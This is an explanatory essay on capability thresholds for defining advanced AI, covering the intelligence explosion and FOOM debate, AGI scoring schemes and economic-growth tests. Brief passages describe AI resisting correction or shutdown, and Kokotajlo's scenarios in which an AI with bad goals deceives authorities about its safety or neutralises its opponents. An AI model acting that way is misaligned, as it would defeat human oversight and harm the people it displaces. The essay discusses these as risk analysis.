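# Capability thresholds for defining advanced AI, and their usefulness as benchmarks

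## What a capability threshold is, and how it differs from an intelligence explosion

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system either has or hasn't reached. One example is holding a conversation as well as an educated adult. A much higher threshold is doing all the work of an AI company's research staff. People who write about the future of AI use thresholds to define "advanced AI", a phrase whose ordinary meaning changes as the technology improves. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, gives that meaning as any AI much more powerful than current AI.

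A capability threshold is easy to confuse with a milestone or a benchmark. A milestone is the first time an AI system reaches a threshold. A benchmark is a fixed test with a score, such as a set of mathematics problems. Even a system with the top score on a benchmark may lack the ability the test was designed to measure. A threshold can be clear even when nobody has a test for it.

The most familiar threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, though people disagree about exactly where to set it. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, which must be a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. These terms all describe points that AI might reach, whereas "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" describe processes. Takeoff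 is the period, fast or slow, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. Writers have confused the two kinds of term for decades, partly because the argument that began the discussion contains both.

### Good's argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Many quotations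 omit that condition, but *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* includes it.

Ultraintelligence is a threshold, and the intelligence explosion is a process that Good expected to begin once a machine crossed it. Despite the word "explosion", his argument doesn't show that the process would be fast, because a machine that needed twenty years to design its successor would satisfy every premise.

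*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), shows the difference between a capability threshold and an intelligence explosion. It defines three levels: AI, at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers first argues, without giving dates, that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, so there will be AI++. He then adds timing, with human-level AI arriving "before long" (stipulated as within centuries) and each later step "soon after" (within decades). A reader can accept the original argument and still reject the timing.

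Chalmers also distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If processor speed doubles every two years and human-level AIs take over designing the processors, then AIs running on the faster chips would need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Machines might get faster this way without getting any smarter, and smarter machines might appear at a steady pace, so neither explosion implies the other.

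A feedback loop does not necessarily lead to an explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) compared the loop to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. In the metaphor, *k* stands for the return an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. If *k* is below one, the process fizzles, as it would if each further step in performance took exponentially more computing power. If *k* is slightly above one, the process resembles the growth of the world economy. An intelligence explosion needs a *k* well above one and quick returns.

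In a real pile, a reaction past the critical threshold can grow slowly enough for the operators to respond, or too fast. In the first human-made critical reaction, at Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The growth was slow because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

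The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). However much ability grows on each trip round the feedback loop, it cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time (the time each trip takes) shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, including today's, in which people still do much of the work, and any that peter out. In this usage, an intelligence explosion is one possible result of recursive self-improvement.

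### The dispute over "FOOM"

The informal name for an intelligence explosion, "FOOM", comes from a late 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. On 1 December Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability", or "AI go FOOM". He used FOOM to mean that the AI would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and able to deliver in short periods technology that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules, whose role in such scenarios is itself disputed).

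This describes a level of capability. In the LessWrong forum thread *Size of the smallest recursively self improving AI*, one commenter was baffled that "FOOM" should refer to a level. The commenter argued that building molecular nanotechnology might be a homework exercise in the twenty-ninth century, and that people could have got there gradually. Perhaps, the commenter suggested, Yudkowsky had described the product of a FOOM and left out the process. The original poster agreed that it was "a terrible definition" and proposed instead an optimisation process that optimises itself in an open-ended way. "Open-ended" is meant to exclude a compiler, a program that translates other programs, which makes itself faster once and then stops. Another commenter doubted that one word should cover both self-improvement and very fast improvement, since either can occur without the other.

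The commenter was right about the word "FOOM", but the complaint does less damage to Yudkowsky's prediction, because the quotation left out half of his sentence. The full sentence defined "fast" separately, as a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The prediction therefore combined a capability level with a speed. It was also "local", meaning that one AI project would pull away from everyone else. A day later, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that was still improving itself but needed fifty years to carry out the changes it had already planned. He considered it as good as flatlined, even if it would eventually go FOOM. Later that month, he was using "FOOM" to mean the increase in capability itself rather than the level reached.

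The definition's phrase about short periods is easy to misread. It refers to how quickly the finished AI produces inventions, not how quickly it was built. An AI that does a decade's research in a week has that ability whether its makers took a month or a century to build it. Newer definitions also set capability thresholds that include the AI's working speed. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes one by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, for AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed.

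Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, later reported a tidier set of definitions. "Rapid capability gain" means that AI goes from fairly low impact to astronomically high impact quickly in absolute terms. A "hard takeoff" is a rapid capability gain that is also discontinuous, and an "intelligence explosion" is a hard takeoff caused by recursive self-improvement. Separating speed from discontinuity matters because progress can be fast and still continuous, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also stresses. But the definitions make "intelligence explosion" narrower than Good's argument requires, because nothing in that argument rules out continuous progress. They also depend on levels, since anyone who wants to time a rapid capability gain has to say what counts as low impact and what counts as astronomically high impact.

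Writers still have not agreed on a vocabulary. Cunningham's collection covers 28 publications, starting with Good's and running to June 2026, and most of the terms appear only once. Some terms name levels, such as a "superhuman coder" or a superintelligence. Others name rates of growth. William Nordhaus put the "Singularity" at the point when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, while Davidson's "explosive growth" begins above 30 percent. A third group names the feedback process itself.

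### One ability, two histories

Suppose that ability had a simple numerical measure, which is a large assumption, and that a dangerous threshold lay at about a thousand times today's value. That is about ten doublings away (2^10 = 1,024). AI would reach the threshold in a month if ability doubled every three days, and in fifty years if it doubled every five years.

In Ord's notation, *A* is ability, and its rate of growth depends on its present level, d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). The time needed to climb from today's level *A*₀ to a threshold *A*′ is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from *A*₀ to *A*′. For steady doubling, *f*(*A*) = *kA*, and the time is ln(*A*′/*A*₀)/*k*. (This *k* is a growth rate, unrelated to the neutron count.) Both histories have the same threshold, but their growth rates differ by a factor of about 600.

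Dangers that come from what the finished system can do are therefore the same in both cases. If an AI at that level could defeat every attempt to correct it or shut it down, it could do so whether reaching that level took a month or fifty years. AISafety.info calls such a system "uncontrollable AI" and notes that it need not be an AGI, since powerful hacking skills might be enough. Development speed also makes no difference to what a self-sufficient AI population could do, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if all humans died. Good's proviso about docility applies in both cases too. Slower development gives people longer to work on making a machine docile, but does not make it docile.

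Other dangers come from the pace. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists decisions that an explosion would force on the world far faster than human institutions are built to handle, such as what rights digital beings should have and who gets the resources of space. This would leave no room for long deliberation or trial and error. In a slow takeoff, according to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, developers who find a flaw in their safety methods can fix it before AI becomes much more powerful, and governments and companies have time to coordinate. Ord adds that self-improvement could make each new model a bigger leap over the last, so that society would lose its chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do.

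Ord's other worry is the gap between a leading project and its rivals, which is where the two histories diverge most. In the fifty-year history, a rival one month behind has AI about 1 percent less able than the leader's. In the one-month history, such a rival is still at today's level, a thousandfold behind, when the leader crosses the threshold. The fear that one project could overpower all the others therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves, unlike the fear that AI could overpower people, which is primarily about how capable AI becomes.

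People were already debating how fast AI must improve for the pessimistic case to hold in 2008. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the core argument did not depend on a FOOM lasting a week and would still hold if it lasted two years. One commenter replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Another thought that keeping it secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. A third warned that a curve that bends upwards looks harmless for most of its rise, as in the example above, where ability is at 3 percent of the threshold halfway through ten doublings, whether the whole rise takes a month, two years or fifty. The commenters were arguing about how much usable warning comes before the point of no return, the date after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer do so to a significant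 degree. Neither a capability level nor a speed of growth is enough on its own to determine how much warning there will be.

### Four jobs for a threshold

People want thresholds for different purposes, and much of the quarrelling over which threshold is best comes from not saying which purpose is meant.

The least demanding use of a threshold is to name a concept. For this, it only has to identify what people care about, and "superintelligence" does that well. Chalmers's comparison with the mouse vividly conveys the size of the gap, and for this purpose it hardly matters that nobody could measure the gap.

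A threshold used in a forecast should be defined precisely enough that two people who predict different dates can later agree on which of them was right. "AGI" is a poor choice for this. AISafety.info reports that some people already apply the term to Gato, a system that handles many tasks with one model, while most reserve it for something at least as generally competent as a human, so two forecasts of "AGI" may concern different events. The "superhuman coder" in Cunningham's collection is a better choice. It is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper, though people could still disagree about what counts as "much".

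A series of thresholds can track AI progress long before the highest one is reached, which a single yes-or-no threshold cannot do. Richard Ngo's "t-AGI" framework grades AI by how long its tasks take a human, from a "1-second AGI" that can recognise objects in an image to a "1-month AGI" that can develop new apps. A related measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled human needs. New estimates come out every few months, but they do not by themselves show what time horizon should cause concern.

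The most demanding use of a capability threshold is to trigger action. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective step if an AI reaches a stated capability threshold. It works only if someone can detect the crossing while the step will still help, so the commitment may use a precursor threshold, a lower level of ability that AI should reach well before the dangerous one. A self-sufficient AI population is about as clear a marker as any of the point at which machines no longer need people, but it would make a poor trigger because the only direct test would be to remove the people.

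A rate of improvement can also trigger action. Among the possible restrictions on self-improving AI, Ord lists both speed limits on the increase in capability per month and enforced pauses when AI reaches particular levels. A limit of one doubling a month would stop the one-month history within days, but in the fifty-year history AI would cross the same dangerous threshold without ever breaking the limit. A pause at a set level would apply in both histories, provided that someone noticed in time in the faster one, where the last doubling before the threshold takes three days.

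## Thresholds set by comparison with human ability

Definitions of advanced AI most often set the required level of capability by comparison with people. The best reason for doing so is that humans are the only general intelligence anyone has observed, as Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI*. A definition that leaves people out is hard to use. For example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that would make the best possible decisions in any environment a computer could simulate. But no computer could run AIXI, so it serves mainly as a theoretical ideal, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

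Psychologists have tested human abilities for more than a century. The human level also matters in practice. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd argues that an AI with narrower abilities than a person's remains a tool, while one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce.

Fourati (2025) points out in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. This is partly why tests of human intelligence work, since a short test can indicate how well someone would do on many abilities it doesn't measure. AI systems don't reliably follow this pattern, so anyone comparing an AI with people has to test many abilities separately and then decide how to combine the results.

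### The educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. To make this testable, they start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. They adapt ten broad abilities from it, leaving out physical skills, and give each a tenth of the total "AGI score", divided among narrower abilities. The threshold is a score of 100 percent, which requires an AI to pass everything.

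| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
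| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
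| Total | | 27 | 57 |

For each narrow ability, the definition describes a task, gives examples and often names an existing test with a pass mark. Common sense is worth two points, and an AI must get more than 85 percent on one set of questions about everyday physics and more than 80 percent on a set of simple moral judgements. Science is also worth two points, and an AI earns one for proficiency in physics, chemistry or biology, and both for proficiency in any two of them. Proficiency means the top grade in an Advanced Placement exam, which American school students take in college-level subjects. That grade often puts a student in roughly the top fifth of those who sit the exam.

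A good result on a named test is not enough. Graders should also check that the AI hasn't memorised the answers, for instance by rewording the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions so that graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition harder to game than a benchmark, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two careful graders can arrive at different totals.

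They chose equal weights to reward breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable. One odd result is that planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Equal weights also don't give the ten abilities equal influence, because an AI with poor vision loses points under several headings. Visual tasks make up four of the ten points for working memory, and some of the speed tests use images too. Poor vision can also lower reasoning scores. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given written descriptions of the puzzles. They conclude that the models' remaining trouble was probably with seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them.

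The scores in the table are out of date. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 mainly because of image and audio support, better mathematics and a larger context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once). Neither model could store new memories, since training fixed what it knew. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the definition's website. Later models would certainly score higher in some areas. Versions of GPT-5 solved between 10 and 18 percent of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles that test what the definition counts as reasoning. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that GPT-5.6 solved more than 90 percent.

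### Averages and weakest links

An AI system that scores 90 percent on each of the ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 100 percent on nine of them and zero on long-term memory storage. But the second system wouldn't retain anything it learned from one day to the next. It couldn't get to know a client, adopt a new procedure or resume last week's project, so it might fail at most jobs despite outscoring the first system on nine of the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example as a warning about their own score, and they recommend publishing an AI's results on all ten abilities alongside the total.

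An average is the right summary if each task draws on a single ability and the question is what share of tasks an AI can do. If every task draws on every ability, the right summary is the lowest score on any ability, which is 90 percent for the steady system and zero for the forgetful one. Real tasks fall between these two cases, but the lowest score is often the better guide, since even following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory together. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a strict rule of this type. To reach a level, an AI must meet a separate threshold in every family of abilities, and its score for each family is its worst result across several sets of tests.

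The minimum is much less useful for tracking progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a minimum of zero, because neither could store memories, so by this measure nothing happened between 2023 and 2025. Fourati makes this complaint and offers a compromise, based on a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here the *s* values are the scores on the *n* abilities. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, high scores compensate less for low ones. The formula approaches the geometric mean (the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together) as *p* approaches zero, and the minimum as *p* approaches minus infinity. Fourati's measure is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58 percent (a point above the figure in the current version of the definition)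 to 24 percent, and GPT-4's falls from 27 percent to 7 percent. The steady system would keep its 90 percent, while the forgetful one would fall to about 38 percent.

The geometric mean depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. Using one hundredth instead would have given about 39 percent, even though GPT-5's memory would be no better. Fourati also points out that the 24 percent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, but percentages on two unrelated scales can easily agree by chance.

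Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold at an average of 100 percent, which an AI can reach only by scoring 100 percent on everything, so the average and the minimum give the same result. At a slightly lower threshold, the average can hide a missing ability. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja reported being more confident in this forecast after seeing newer models. Yet an AI could score 96 percent with no associative memory, a four-point ability that includes remembering a user's corrections and following a procedure learned earlier in the week.

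A forecast of this kind should therefore include a minimum score for each of the ten broad abilities as well as a total. A system could meet all of these minimums and still have gaps within an ability. Planning, for example, is worth only one of the ten points for reasoning, so the steady system could have scored its 90 percent on reasoning without being able to plan.

### Depth and breadth

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) rates an AI's performance separately from its generality. Performance is how well the AI does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. The result is a grid with six rows for performance and two columns for generality.

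| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
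| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet |

Most of these ratings date from 2023. A September 2025 revision still listed no general system above Emerging, though by early 2026 some users of newer models were claiming that AGI had arrived.

The "Competent" standard is higher than its name suggests, because it compares AI with the median adult who has the skill in question. Morris and colleagues would judge an AI's English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. Nobody is at once a median translator, accountant and programmer, let alone a median practitioner of most other skills, so a Competent AGI would have a wider range than any individual. Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid this kind of standard by comparing AI with a single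 educated person rather than with the combined skills of many.

To earn a general rating, an AI must reach the stated percentile on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks that is, but they expect it to be very high and below 100 percent, since individual people are also bad at some things and still count as generally intelligent. Showing that an AI has not reached a level is easier than showing that it has, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the AI can't.

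Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two columns. Generality, they argue, "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property", and people who want to forecast an AI's impact need to know how general it is. They propose five levels, each with its own standard:

- G.1: the AI masters one task, such as a single game.
- G.2: it masters a closely related set of tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across several domains that call on different mental abilities.
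- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, whereas the DeepMind grid would call both narrow. Their criticism of the grid is fair, although Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which allows for degrees. One weakness of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels is the breadth of G.3, which stretches from a few domains to nearly half of them. They put both ChatGPT-3.5 and the considerably more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet there. They also don't say how well an AI must do a task before it counts as working successfully.

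Each scheme fixes the quantity that the other measures. Let *g*(*q*) be the share of human cognitive tasks on which an AI reaches at least the *q*th percentile of skilled adults. Morris and colleagues fix the share at a high value, which they don't state, and ask how large *q* can be. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in effect fix *q*, also without stating it, and ask how large the share is. The whole curve is more informative than either answer. Two AIs that at least match the median skilled adult on 60 percent of tasks would have very different effects on the world if one ranked in the top 1 percent on half of all tasks and the other on almost none.

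### Which humans?

Many definitions of AGI exclude most humans. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes one that requires AI to "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans", which no living person could do. The educated-adult standard is much lower but still requires calculus and top exam grades. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person rather than anyone with a college degree. Critics argue that if people are the model of general intelligence, a test most people would fail measures something else. Such a test also makes AI look further behind ordinary people than it is.

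In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier efforts, including the educated-adult definition, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. They propose giving the same tests, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The tests would cover ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and show what percentage of the sample an AI beats on each. One of the profiles they describe is an AI that scores above the median on all ten. That standard could exclude most people, because it applies to every faculty at once.

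Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would do so. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share must be larger. But even if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be only one in eleven.

One reply is that a threshold for AI isn't meant to decide which people are intelligent. Todd points out that employers fill most jobs with people who specialise in the work, so an AI that beats a random adult at everything might still be a poor substitute for most of the workforce. This is a good defence of high standards for anyone interested in AI's effects on the world, but it doesn't justify calling those standards "human-level" or treating an AI that falls short of them as lacking general intelligence.

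A related difficulty is that people who fail a calculus test could often learn calculus. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data. An AI might therefore pass a test without the general ability that a pass would indicate in a person, and a person who has that ability might fail. Testing how well an AI learns something new would make the comparison fairer. Burnell and colleagues include learning among their ten faculties, but also list it among the areas where good tests are scarce.

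A human-level threshold also depends on what tools and how much time people are given. As a commenter on Todd's essay observed, a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without, and mathematical software or extra time raises the standard again. Morris and colleagues suggest that the right comparison may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because it would replace such a driver. "Human level" therefore covers a range of thresholds, and the gap between the lowest and highest may be wide, since an AI could match the average adult at everything years before it matched the best specialist in every field.

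### The uneven machine

If an AI's abilities reach the human level at different times, it matches people in everything only when the last ability reaches that level, and by then the others may be far ahead. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. If the first model to score above 95 percent arrives at the end of 2028, AI will have had three more years to improve at mathematics, which a score that stops at 100 can't show. On this view there may never be a period of human-level AI, because an AI could go from having one serious weakness to being superhuman at most things and at least equal to people in the rest.

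There is good evidence that AI abilities are uneven. *Four Phases of AGI* divides AI into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent bands, but acknowledges that the bands are blurry, because a below-human system can already read faster and know more than any person. Todd judged in early 2026 that the best models were superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks lasting several hours, but worse than almost everyone at managing a job that lasts more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

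Requiring AI to match people in every ability therefore sets a threshold that is a late warning of danger. Hendrycks and colleagues don't present their AGI threshold as an early warning. They define separate thresholds for two dangerous kinds of AI, which might arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure.

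A stronger reply is that the last missing ability may matter more than how far the system exceeds humans in the others. A system that forgets everything overnight can't run a long project alone, however good it becomes at mathematics. Once it can remember, it might need no human partner. If so, a threshold based on the system's weakest ability marks the right moment.

How far this reply succeeds depends on whether developers can work around the weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". One example is loading the whole record of a project into a model's context window each time, instead of giving the model a lasting memory. They consider this expensive and brittle, and expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system, including its built-in tools, so a successful workaround would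 count in its favour. The same AI could therefore reach the human level under one approach but not the other.

Workarounds matter less when a danger depends on only a few abilities. Morris and colleagues warn that an AI might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Such an AI could be dangerous even if it were rated no higher than Emerging on most tasks.

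## Thresholds set by effects on the economy and on research

Defining advanced AI by its effects avoids most of these comparisons with people. If AI does most of a country's paid work, it hardly matters whether it has a lasting memory or rereads the project record each day. Effects are also what most people ultimately care about. And while developers can raise a model's exam score by training it on similar questions, they have no similar shortcut for doubling the world economy's output.

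Economic and research effects have many causes and often lag behind advances in technology. A company's profits depend on its competitors as well as its technology, and a new machine can stay in a laboratory for years before it changes how anyone works. A threshold based on such effects therefore needs a way to measure the effect and a reason to think that AI caused it.

### Paid work and profits

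OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To apply this definition, someone would have to list the work that people do for pay, weight each kind by its value and find out whether AI does it better. The weights are hard to set because AI changes them. If AI makes translation almost free, translation shrinks as a share of the economy's value, and the jobs that AI can't do make up more of it. AI could therefore keep taking over jobs and still fall short of "most". The definition also doesn't specify whether AI must be doing the work or only be able to do it.

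OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, needed a threshold that was easier to check, because some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI. According to Simon Willison's history of the clause, the news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies' 2023 agreement included a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

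A profit test suits a contract because accountants can measure profits, but it is a poor definition of AGI. The $100 billion figure was based on what OpenAI owed its investors, not on how capable an AI must be to earn that much. If a rival gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's profits could collapse while its technology stayed the same. A company might also earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that couldn't do most jobs. Applying the test would have been harder than counting profits, because it concerned the ability to generate them, which somebody would have had to judge before the money came in.

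OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025 so that a panel would have to verify that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 the companies removed the AGI clause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2026). The two companies, which had a great deal of money at stake, had tried a profit figure and then a panel before settling on fixed dates. OpenAI's new statement of principles, also from April 2026, put less weight on AGI than its charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*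 (2026).

### Growth of the world economy

Transformative AI is a broader idea, which Holden Karnofsky defines in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". This definition has no numerical threshold, so forecasters usually add one, typically a rate of economic growth.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a well-known test for a slow takeoff, quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling.

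For output to double in four years, it must grow by about 19 percent a year, because 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19. The world economy has recently grown by roughly 3 percent a year. At that rate, output takes more than 23 years to double.

| Growth rate | Time to double | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | Roughly the recent rate |
| 19% a year | 4 years | The first doubling in Christiano's slow takeoff |
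| 30% a year | 2.6 years | Ten times the recent rate |
| 100% a year | 1 year | The later doubling in Christiano's test |

AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC. If the past is a guide, a four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling. But estimates of world output in 4000 BC are very rough, and workers then could not be copied the way software can.

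Even modern output figures can fail to reflect a large change in what AI can do. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI can make cheaper and half on goods that it can't, and always buy the two in the same proportions. If AI cuts the price of the first group to a tenth, the same money buys about 1.8 times as much as before. If AI cuts it to a ten-thousandth, the same money buys only 2.0 times as much. The further advance in technology is enormous, but it has almost no effect on the total because the goods that AI can't make cheaper already account for nearly all the cost. In practice people would buy more of whatever became cheap, but the goods that didn't would still limit the total.

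### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is the most thorough critique of these tests. GDP (gross domestic product) is the usual measure of a country's output. Kokotajlo focuses instead on the point of no return, when it becomes too late to reduce the risk from AI, because a forecast is most useful if it tells people how long they have left to do so. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but each might depend on different abilities and follow them after a different delay, so anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why. Kokotajlo compares using growth trends to predict AI to using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

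In several of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the point of no return comes before AI speeds up economic growth. The skills needed to win at politics or war may be easier for AI to acquire than those needed to speed up the whole economy. The first very capable systems may also be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, though one that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth the money as a political faction's secret adviser. Economic growth also requires new factories and products, whereas an AI with bad goals might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked. Rival governments might keep their best systems to themselves, so that growth stayed ordinary even as AI became much more capable.

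Output can also be a misleading measure of whether takeoff is fast or slow. Kokotajlo cares about whether people see smaller failures first, whether they take the risk seriously and whether several projects are in contention. In one scenario, all three conditions are met, but useful inventions take years to spread, and growth then leaps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent. This would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. In another, a government builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. The AGI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff would count as slow under the test, even though the point of no return came almost without warning.

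Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output didn't accelerate sharply until the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo concludes that for much of the world the point of no return came well before this acceleration.

Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the post, Christiano thinks AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier technologies did. Companies could then use each generation of AI, and the economy could speed up, in the months or years before a much better one existed. This is the best reply to Kokotajlo, because most of the scenarios rely on slow deployment.

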